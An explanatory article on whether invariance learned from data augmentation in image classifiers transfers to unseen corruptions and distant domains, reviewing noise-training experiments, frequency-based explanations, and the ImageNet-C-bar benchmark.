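# Does invariance learned from data augmentation carry over to new corruptions and distant image domains?

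## Invariance, augmentation and unfamiliar images

Data augmentation means training a model on randomly altered copies of its examples while keeping their labels. It is a standard step in building image classifiers, neural networks that assign an image a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Developers usually want a classifier's output to depend on what a picture shows, not on camera tilt or lighting, so they vary such properties in the training images. Cameras, weather and subject matter usually change after the training data are collected, so it matters in practice whether the effect of augmentation carries over to other kinds of image.

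MNIST is a widely used collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Without augmentation, a network trained on it receives the same image of a "4" upright on every pass through the data. With rotation augmentation, the training program turns the image by a random angle each time, perhaps 45 degrees on one pass and 180 on the next, and pairs every version with the label 4. The training loss, the number that training reduces, then stays high unless the network gives "4" a high probability at all those angles. The alterations must leave the label correct. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) dropped the nines from their rotated digits in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*.

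The property that augmentation aims at is invariance. Write f for the network, x for an image, and gx for the image after a transformation g, such as a quarter turn. The network is invariant to a set of transformations if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every g in the set and every image x. All the versions of one image that the set produces make up its orbit. For the "4" and the rotations that Kvinge and colleagues used, the orbit has eight members, one for each multiple of 45 degrees, and an invariant network returns the same output for all eight. Much of the research on this subject appears under the heading of equivariance, a broader property in which the output changes in step with the input, as a box drawn around a ship should turn when the picture turns. Invariance is the case where the output does not change at all.

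The words "every image x" make this a demanding definition. They cover photographs, drawings and television static as much as digits.

### What a low training loss guarantees

Training with augmentation minimises a loss averaged over the versions of each training image and then over all the training images. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) point out that minimising this loss does not generally produce an invariant function, meaning one with f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g. They proved an exception for linear models with a strictly convex loss (one with a single best solution) and transformations that act linearly on the pixels. In that case the best weights are symmetric, and because a linear model applies the same weights to every input, the invariance holds for all inputs. The proof does not cover deep networks, because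 they are not linear and their training problem is not convex.

For squared error it is possible to say exactly how much a low loss does guarantee. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, derived a decomposition for models of molecules, which takes a simple form in the invariant case. Let y be the correct answer and a(x) the average of the network's outputs across the orbit of x. Then

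average of (f(gx) − y)² = (a(x) − y)² + average of (f(gx) − a(x))²

The left side is the loss on one augmented example. The first term on the right is the error of the averaged prediction, and the second is the spread of the outputs across the orbit. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the network returns 0.9 for an upright image and 0.7 for the same image on its side. The loss is 0.05, of which 0.04 comes from the average being 0.8 instead of 1 and 0.01 comes from the difference between the two outputs. Neither term can be negative, so the spread must be low when the loss is low.

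Augmentation encourages invariance only on the images that enter the loss. On familiar inputs the effect can be strong and quick. In a network that predicts the forces on atoms, Shen and colleagues found that the spread fell to about 0.1% of the loss on held-out molecules within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) likewise found that augmentation made the final layer respond more consistently to rotation on most of the six kinds of task they tried, the exception being colouring black-and-white pictures. But the equation doesn't limit the spread on inputs from other domains, so two networks with the same loss on rotated digits can behave quite differently on rotated photographs.

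A second gap appears even on the training images. A classifier can give the right label across a whole orbit while its representations, the vectors it computes just before its final classifying layer, differ. The loss allows this because it compares each output with a label but doesn't compare the network's internal values for different versions of an image. Kvinge and colleagues give a small example with two numbers in place of an image and swapping them as the transformation. The first stage doubles the first number, turning (3, 1) into (6, 1) and the swapped pair (1, 3) into (2, 3). The second stage adds the first number to twice the second and divides by four. The result is 2 both times, although the intermediate values differ. If the representation is invariant, however, everything computed from it is too.

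Trained networks do this as well. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained a small five-layer network on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. It classified 94.0% of test digits correctly, yet its representations of the same digit in different orientations were far apart. The saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, also changed with the orientation. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a separate set of features for each orientation. If they are right, the invariance might fail on new kinds of images because training matched the separate features to one another only on digits, and they need not match on a picture of a shoe.

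One theoretical result does show symmetry carrying over to unfamiliar images, but for the average of many networks. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) expect a single augmented network to be only approximately symmetric, and only on data like its training data. They proved, however, that the average output of infinitely many infinitely wide networks, differing only in their random starting weights, is exactly symmetric on every input, including inputs far from the training data, if training covers the full set of transformations. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends this to networks of finite width, under conditions on the architecture and the starting weights. Gerken and Kessel's theorem gives only limited reassurance, because the symmetry holds at every stage of training, even before the first step, when their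 formula gives an average output of zero for every image. Most of the experiments on unfamiliar images also concern single networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a single network's output is symmetric.

### Measuring invariance

Since exact invariance is rare, researchers measure how far a network falls short of it. The invariance error is the average change in the output or representation across an orbit. In the form that Kvinge and colleagues use, one takes N images and K transformations, computes the orbit average a(x) for each image, and then averages the distance d between each version's output and that orbit average:

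invariance error = (1 / NK) × the sum of d(f(gx), a(x)) over all images x and transformations g

A lower error means more invariance on those images, and zero means perfect invariance. The error depends on both the network and the images, so the same network can have a low error on digits and a high one on photographs. Kvinge and colleagues used 50 images at a time and found that adding more made no substantial difference.

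For representations the raw distance has an awkward defect. If one multiplies every representation by ten and divides the weights of the final layer by ten, the classifier's outputs do not change at all, but its invariance error grows tenfold. The remedy is to divide by a typical distance:

normalised invariance error = invariance error / M

where M is the average distance between the network's representations of different images. If the eight versions of a "4" lie on average 2 units from their centre, and different images lie 20 units apart, the normalised error is 0.1, and rotation is a minor disturbance. If different images lie only 4 units apart, it is 0.5, and the orbit of one digit runs into its neighbours. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) uses a close variant, the distance between two transformed versions of one object divided by the average distance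 between two random samples. On that scale a value near 1 means that transforming an image moves its representation about as far as replacing it with another. M also has to come from some set of images. On unfamiliar data Kvinge and colleagues computed it from the unfamiliar images themselves, so both halves of the fraction change from one dataset to the next.

One can measure invariance in the network's representation, its logits or its softmax output, and the results may differ. The final layer uses the representation to compute the logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these into class probabilities, the softmax output. The usual distance between softmax outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Logits are the stricter test, as Moskalev and colleagues note, because adding the same amount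 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give the same softmax output as scores of 5 and 3.

Accuracy under a transformation is another separate quantity. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish the probability that the prediction for an altered image equals the true label from the probability that it equals the prediction for the original. A network that calls a cat a dog at every angle is perfectly consistent but always wrong about that cat. The digit classifiers of Moskalev and colleagues show the opposite mismatch. The network with learned invariance was 94.0% accurate, close to the 94.6% of a comparison network with invariance built into its design, but its invariance error at the logits was 98.6, compared with 0 for the other network.

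A function that returns the same output for every image is perfectly invariant but useless as a classifier, so a low invariance error alone does not show that a network has learned anything useful. On one established measure, Schlesinger and colleagues found that an untrained network with nearly constant output had an error of 0.25, while a network trained with rotation augmentation had a higher error of 0.37.

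### Invariance by design

The comparison network above had built-in invariance, which comes from shared weights and pooling in the architecture. Suppose a layer applies one small filter in four orientations, using the same weights each time, and keeps the average or the largest of the four responses. A quarter turn of the image reshuffles the responses among the orientations, so the pooled value does not change. This is true for any image and any weights, including random ones. A simpler way to get invariance is to run an ordinary network on every member of the orbit and average the results, which Lyle and colleagues call feature averaging.

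Built-in rotation invariance is exact for quarter turns, which only move pixels to new places on the grid. A 45-degree turn requires interpolation between pixels and cuts off the corners, so the invariance is only approximate. Kvinge and colleagues masked their images to a circle to limit these effects. Built-in invariance also takes extra computation and memory, and the designer has to know the symmetry in advance and be able to express it in the architecture. Augmentation needs only a program that alters images, so it is the practical choice for fog or sensor noise.

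### Four ways of being unfamiliar

Test images are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training images. The size of the difference varies widely. An image may show a familiar object through a corruption that was absent from training, a new object in a familiar kind of picture, or a familiar object in a new style. Images from distant domains differ even more because they are another kind of image, such as natural photographs shown to a network trained on digits.

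Corruptions are low-level distortions that leave an image's content recognisable. The standard test of robustness to them is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions in four categories to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
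| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test. The usual summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, one adds up a network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a common baseline, scored 76.7 after training on clean images. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions and five severities to the test set of CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images in ten classes. It requires little enough compute for experiments that train hundreds of networks.

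Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) explain in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that anyone who knows the corruptions beforehand can trivially adapt to the test by adding them to the augmentations, whereas a robust model should handle distortions that no benchmark includes yet.

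The main test for new styles is ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so a network trained only on ImageNet is trained on few such images. The team searched mainly on Flickr with phrases like "lighthouse cartoon", paid crowd workers to select the images that showed the right object, and had graduate students check the results. They used only 200 classes partly because some objects, such as radiators, seldom appear in art, and partly so that wrong answers would be serious errors rather than confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier.

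Every image in these three benchmarks belongs to a class the network knows, so researchers can report accuracy. They usually can't do this for new objects and distant domains. For example, a photograph of a truck has no correct label for a network trained on digits, but researchers can still measure how much the network's output changes when the truck is upside down.

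## Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

A simple way to test whether learned invariance carries over to new corruptions is to train a network on images with one kind of random noise and test it on similar images with another kind. If the network has learned to ignore noise in general, its accuracy should stay high under both. Two early experiments of this type, published in 2018 and 2020, led to nearly opposite conclusions.

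### Better than people on one distortion, near chance on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and neural networks recognise images altered in twelve ways, including noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and changed colours. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. In each of 82,880 trials, a person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a patterned mask, and then chose one of the 16 categories. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs matched people on greyscale and altered colours but did worse on everything else. Under strong noise, one of them, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image "bottle".

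The team then trained new networks directly on distorted images. Each was a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs that started from random weights. They distorted each training image at a strength chosen at random from the levels in the test, which ran from none to very strong. Networks trained on a single distortion beat the human observers on that distortion by a large margin, so this architecture can learn to handle heavy noise.

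The gains rarely carried over. Training on one distortion helped slightly with a few others and hurt with some. The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, up to a fixed limit in either direction. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white. A network trained on either one scored close to the 6.25% expected by chance with 16 categories when tested on the other.

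Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, including only one of the two types of noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it. Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did improve on a few untrained distortions, but the researchers suspect the improvement came largely from training those networks for twice as long.

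A plausible reason for the failure is that the two kinds of noise require different methods. The team lowered the contrast of each image to 30% before adding noise, so on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) the original pixels lay between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper pixels, at exactly 0 or 1, were then easy to tell from intact ones, and a network could learn to ignore them. That method is useless against uniform noise, which alters every pixel. Averaging neighbouring pixels works better on uniform noise, but a few black or white pixels can badly distort an average. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it fits how augmentation works, since a method that succeeds on the training noise lowers the training loss even if it works on no other noise.

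### Tuned noise that helped more widely

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better transfer on ImageNet-C. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained it further, adding noise to half the images in each batch. One version used Gaussian noise, which draws each pixel's change from a bell curve. Of the standard deviations σ they tried, about 0.5 worked best, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Another version used speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels and is not among the 15 test corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

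| Test corruption | No noise in training | Speckle noise in training | Gaussian noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 58 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 58 | 59 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 57 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 |
| Frosted glass blur | 27 | 32 | 38 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 44 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 58 | 62 |
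| Average of all 15 | 39 | 46 | 49 |

Training on speckle noise doubled accuracy on impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, even though the training did not include it. Geirhos and colleagues did not find this kind of transfer. The gains were smaller outside the noise category. Gaussian training raised average accuracy on the other 12 corruptions from 42.3% to 47.1%, with no gain on contrast and a small loss on fog. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, falling from 76.1% to 75.9%.

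Rusak and colleagues also developed adversarial noise training, in which a small second network, the generator, learns what noise causes the most classification errors. The generator must draw the noise for each pixel independently and keep its total size fixed. The two networks train in alternation. Half of the classifier's images are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator, and 20% carry noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays resistant to older noise. Adversarial noise training raised accuracy to 51.1% on all 15 corruptions but only to 47.7% on the 12 that are not noise, so most of the gain over Gaussian training came from better resistance to noise. A variant whose noise could form patterns three pixels across was somewhat more accurate on snow (39% against 36%).

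### Why the conclusions differ

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiment used "vastly higher noise severities", and a rough calculation supports this. The strongest uniform noise ranged from −0.9 to 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.9/√3, or about 0.52. The image had only 30% of its contrast, so this is comparable to a standard deviation of 1.7 on a full-contrast image, before the program clipped values below black or above white. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38. By the same calculation, however, five of the eight noise levels in the 2018 experiment were about that strong or weaker, so the networks also trained on mild noise.

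Very heavy noise may also change the kind of rule a network learns. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) reports that simple networks trained on badly degraded images of digits, characters and clothes learn to classify roughly by comparing each input with the average image of each class. This may not extend to ImageNet, where objects vary so much in position and background that an average image would be of little use.

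The share of clean images in the training data also matters. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that a network can become specialised to one strength of noise, which they call σ-overfitting. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has nearly the same total size, about σ√d, in every image with d pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.05 has a size of about 2.8. If every training image carries that noise, the network trains only on inputs about 2.8 away from a clean image, and never on weaker noise. The network's loss was lowest near the training strength and rose when there was less noise.

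Adding noise to only half of the images reduced the problem. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy was 74.6% without noise training, 80.5% with noise on every image and 85.0% with noise on half. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the figures were 47.5%, 46.7% and 55.2%, so only adding noise to half of the images helped. But σ-overfitting can't fully explain the near-chance scores from 2018, because those networks were trained on a range of noise strengths that included zero.

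Another experiment shows that a network can accurately classify images with a kind of noise left out of its training. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of the corruptions they could apply, at matching severity. When impulse noise was left out, accuracy on it was 90%, compared with 54% after ordinary training. The design resembles that of Geirhos and colleagues' eight-distortion networks, but here the training set included several other kinds of noise and the test noise was milder.

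The network's initial weights may also matter. Geirhos and colleagues trained from random weights on about a fifth of ImageNet, whereas Rusak and colleagues began with a fully trained network and got worse results when they trained from scratch. None of these studies varied severity, clean images and initial weights separately, so the contribution of each remains unclear. The 2018 result from Geirhos and colleagues is best read as a failure under particular, harsh conditions. It still shows that two noises can look alike to people without being interchangeable in training, although Mintun and colleagues later found that augmentations tend to work best on corruptions that resemble them.

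### Fine detail, broad patterns and fog

Training on noise helps a lot with other noise, somewhat with blur, and little or not at all with fog and changes in contrast. Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up its broad features, such as the change from bright sky to dark ground, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges. Most of the strength of a natural photograph is in the low frequencies.

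Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so the noise hides fine detail but leaves broad patterns visible. A network that relies on fine detail is therefore often wrong on noisy training images, and training shifts it towards broad patterns. Afterwards, its accuracy drops little when another kind of noise disturbs the fine detail or a blur removes it. Fog and reduced contrast, however, mainly alter the broad patterns, which the network now relies on more.

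This works only if both frequency ranges contain information a network can use. Yin and colleagues confirmed that they do by training and testing networks on filtered ImageNet images. Accuracy exceeded 30% on images that looked like simple blobs of colour and reached 50% on images containing only fine detail that people could barely see.

The team measured a trained network's sensitivity to different frequencies by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made it much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. When the team added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one.

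The changes in accuracy followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% and on impulse noise from 54% to 83%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 72% and on contrast from 82% to 57%. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 42% to 68% on impulse noise but fell from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast. These losses are much larger than the two points Rusak and colleagues recorded on fog. Yin and colleagues added noise of varying strength to every image, whereas Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, which may have helped the network keep using fine detail.

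The team also found a similar trade-off without training on noise, when they placed a filter in front of a CIFAR-10 network to remove high frequencies from its input. Accuracy rose from 73% to 89% on Gaussian blur, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. This is good evidence that reliance on broad patterns causes at least part of the loss on fog. That reliance explains less of the gain on noise, since the filter raised accuracy on impulse noise only to 60%, compared with 83% from noise training.

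One prediction from this account failed. Yin and colleagues constructed "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. If frequency were all that mattered, training on fog noise should have helped with fog. The training made the network less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because photographs carry so much of their information there. Fog noise also matches only the strength of the waves, not how they line up to form a bank of fog.

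Augmentation can also improve accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations that its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. Without its brightness and contrast operations, AutoAugment raised accuracy to 95% on both the fog and contrast corruptions, and raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%.

### Newer evidence

In more recent work, training on one kind of noise again improves accuracy on others, but accuracy on fog doesn't always fall. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, rather than a ResNet, without labels and added Gaussian noise to one square patch of each image. They then fitted a simple classifier to its representations of clean images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the noise patches raised accuracy from 17.3% to 44.9% on impulse noise and from 21.3% to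 45.7% on shot noise. Accuracy rose by about two points each on fog and contrast and fell slightly on defocus and Gaussian blur. Because the patches leave the rest of each image clean, fine detail may stay more useful to the network than when noise covers the whole image. Rusak and colleagues' comparison included an older network trained with such patches, which scored 54% on fog, against 46% for ordinary training.

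*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) supports the frequency account. It attributes errors under fog to networks' reliance on low-frequency cues that fog disrupts, and reports that removing low-frequency components improved performance by up to 40%. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), penalising large weights during training made a network favour low frequencies. This network handled low-resolution images better than an ordinary one, as the account predicts, but did worse under Gaussian noise. The paper's explanation is that Gaussian noise damages broad patterns too, and the network had no fine detail to fall back on. A preference for low frequencies is therefore not enough to protect against noise, which counts against the simplest form of the account. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found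 that the frequencies that matter most vary with the dataset, training method and architecture.

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) found that adding salt-and-pepper noise to 10% of CIFAR-10 training images gave most of the available improvement on that same noise. This finding doesn't show how far the benefit carries over to other kinds of noise.

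Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) also found poor transfer in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, where they added noise to a small network's internal values instead of its input images. They measured how an alteration such as motion blur changed those values and generated random noise with the same correlations. They then added this noise while retraining the later layers on clean pictures of clothing. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with noise modelled on motion blur and 30% with no noise. But noise modelled on one everyday alteration gave little or no protection against most others.

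## Corruptions that resemble the augmentations, and corruptions that do not

Researchers who test robustness to unseen corruptions usually remove the test corruptions from their augmentations. Mintun and colleagues showed with a small experiment that this precaution may not be enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with a single type of augmentation, and tested them all on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Networks trained with geometric augmentations, such as shifts, did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained with colour augmentations did no better.

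The likely reason is that the training program blended several randomly altered copies of each image. When the copies are a few pixels apart, the result resembles a photograph from a moving camera. The networks had in effect trained on a kind of blur, although blur was not one of the augmentations.

A network may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has learned to ignore corruptions in general, or because its augmentations happen to look like the 15 corruptions in the test. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption.

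### The nearest augmentation

Two programs can produce similar-looking images by quite different calculations, so comparing the programs, or even individual pixels, is of little use. Mintun and colleagues instead compared what each transform does to a network's representation. Let h(x) be the representation of image x in a network trained with only the default augmentation. The feature of a transform t is then

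φ(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

This is the average shift that the transform causes in the representation. Two transforms are similar if their features lie close together.

An augmentation scheme is random and produces many different transforms, so one still has to decide which of them to compare with the corruption. An obvious choice is to take the centre of all the augmentations and measure its distance to the centre of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues used the nearest augmentation instead. For a set A of sampled augmentations and a corruption c, the minimal sample distance (MSD) is

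MSD = minimum over a in A of ‖ φ(a) − average of φ(c) ‖

where the average runs over random instances of the corruption, such as blurs in different directions.

The distance from a corruption to the centre of the augmentations can be very different from the MSD, which is the distance to the nearest augmentation. Suppose all the features lie on a line, with the corruption at 0, one augmentation in a hundred at 1 and the rest at 10. The centre of the augmentations is then 9.91 away from the corruption, but the MSD is only 1. The MSD is the better guide if a network can learn from rare examples.

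To check this, the team trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise fell, the distance between centres grew steadily, but the error and the MSD both stayed low until the share was almost zero. Choosing a scheme by the distance between centres would also work against variety, because a scheme centred on one corruption is probably too narrow to help with others.

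A further experiment used AugMix, which applies short chains of random alterations to copies of an image and blends the results. The team drew 100,000 AugMix transforms, ranked them by distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on fixed subsets. About 1,000 randomly chosen transforms gave the same accuracy as full AugMix training, which normally uses about 5 million. About 100 of the nearest transforms gave slightly better accuracy than full AugMix. Choosing the nearest transforms raised accuracy by only around one percentage point, while choosing the most distant lowered it by around five. Including some transforms similar to the corruptions therefore mattered more than using them often, and a scheme can include many kinds of alteration with little loss of accuracy.

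### Testing 512 augmentation schemes

For a broader test, Mintun and colleagues formed every subset of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour, which gave 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and compared the network's error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption with the scheme's MSD to that corruption, calculated from 100,000 sampled augmentations. They summarised the relationship with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the scheme with the smaller distance always has the smaller error and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

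The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Brightness may be a poor fit because the feature is an average over images. If brightening shifts the representations of dark and light pictures in different directions, the shifts partly cancel. For fog, the correlation across the 512 schemes was 0.68, but the MSD did not correctly predict the error of AutoAugment, the mixture of transformations that did well on fog in Yin and colleagues' tests.

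Results for particular pairs of alterations and corruptions suggest that this correlation does not arise simply because varied schemes are better. Variety could produce such a correlation, since a scheme with more kinds of alteration has more chances to produce a sample near any given corruption and might reduce error for some unrelated reason. But adding "solarize", which creates bright pixels, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise and hardly changed the distance to motion blur, while adding horizontal shifts did the opposite. The experiment with AugMix subsets is stronger evidence, because it compared sets of the same size that differed in their distance to the corruptions.

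Many networks rescale their internal values using averages recorded during training. Part of the benefit may come from changes to these averages, a simpler mechanism than learning new visual features. The team took a network trained with default augmentation and updated only these averages, using augmented images. The MSD still correlated with error, though less strongly than after full training.

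### Building a test from dissimilar corruptions

If augmentations help on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, they should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They began with 30 new corruptions adapted from online image filters and noise patterns, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image. Each had ten severity levels, all mild enough for people to recognise the image.

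The new corruptions had to be about as difficult as those in ImageNet-C, because the harshest distortions tend to be the most distant and a search for distance alone would probably select them. The team sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five severities, and kept only those on which a baseline network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. For each candidate, they measured how far its corruptions were from their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C, this time using distances between centres. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance became the new benchmark. They include plasma noise, a checkerboard, concentric waves, sparkles and a distortion like refracted light. The team fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation scheme performed, so they didn't select corruptions to make particular schemes fail. They built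 CIFAR-10-C-bar in the same way.

### How much of the gain survives

The table shows error rates in percent for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The last column gives the reduction in error on ImageNet-C-bar as a share of the reduction on ImageNet-C, both relative to the baseline.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Reduction on each | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
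| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 and 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 and 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 and 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 and 9.4 | 55% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 and 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 and 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 and 1.1 | 13% |

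DeepAugment distorts photographs in varied ways by passing them through an image-processing network while disturbing the network's internal calculations. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the styles of other pictures. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of each image.

Every scheme lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian and AugMix had almost the same error on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was 4.2 points better on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian is the narrowest scheme in the table, so its weaker result fits the idea that a scheme helps mainly on corruptions similar to the distortions it produces. The percentage for AutoAugment is rough because its gains were small to begin with and results varied by a few tenths of a point between training runs.

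CIFAR-10 gave the same order with larger shares. AutoAugment kept 80% of its gain, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%.

All seven schemes in the table still beat the baseline on corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reduced error by 9.4 points on these corruptions, more than AugMix alone did on ImageNet-C. The broad schemes kept over half of their gains. Mintun and colleagues suggest this is because a scheme with many kinds of alteration is more likely to include one close to any given new corruption.

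The results for individual corruptions weaken the optimistic interpretation. Nearly half of AugMix's improvement on ImageNet-C-bar came from "blue noise sample", where its error was 43.2%, compared with 68.6% for the baseline. This corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and its large measured distance may reflect a flaw in the distance measure. AutoAugment did best on the checkerboard corruption, perhaps because its geometric transformations leave parts of the image empty, much as the checkerboard hides parts of it. Without these two corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, about the same as the baseline's 57.4%, and AugMix's would have been 54.3%. DeepAugment with AugMix would still have had an error of about 49.8%, so its advantage does not depend on these two corruptions. It reduced error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to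 48.0%, but on inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

### Models that do not rely on augmentation

The new corruptions might be harder for any robust network, even though they were matched on the baseline. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from sources other than data augmentation, such as more training data or a different architecture.

| Model | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
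|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt trained on weakly labelled images | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| Noisy Student (EfficientNet-B0) | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three of the five models did better on ImageNet-C-bar and none did much worse, so the new benchmark isn't harder in general. The control is imperfect because Noisy Student also uses augmentation as part of its training.

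Robustness gains that don't come from augmentation can also shrink on ImageNet-C-bar. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) froze a network's first layers early in training, when those layers responded most consistently to clean and corrupted images. They left out advanced augmentations such as AugMix to isolate the effect of freezing. On 100-class versions of the two benchmarks, freezing cut a WideResNet-50's mean corruption error by 15.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 5.3 on ImageNet-C-bar. The second gain is about a third of the first, as it was with Stylized-ImageNet. With MobileViT and MambaOut, two other architectures, the gain was larger on ImageNet-C-bar.

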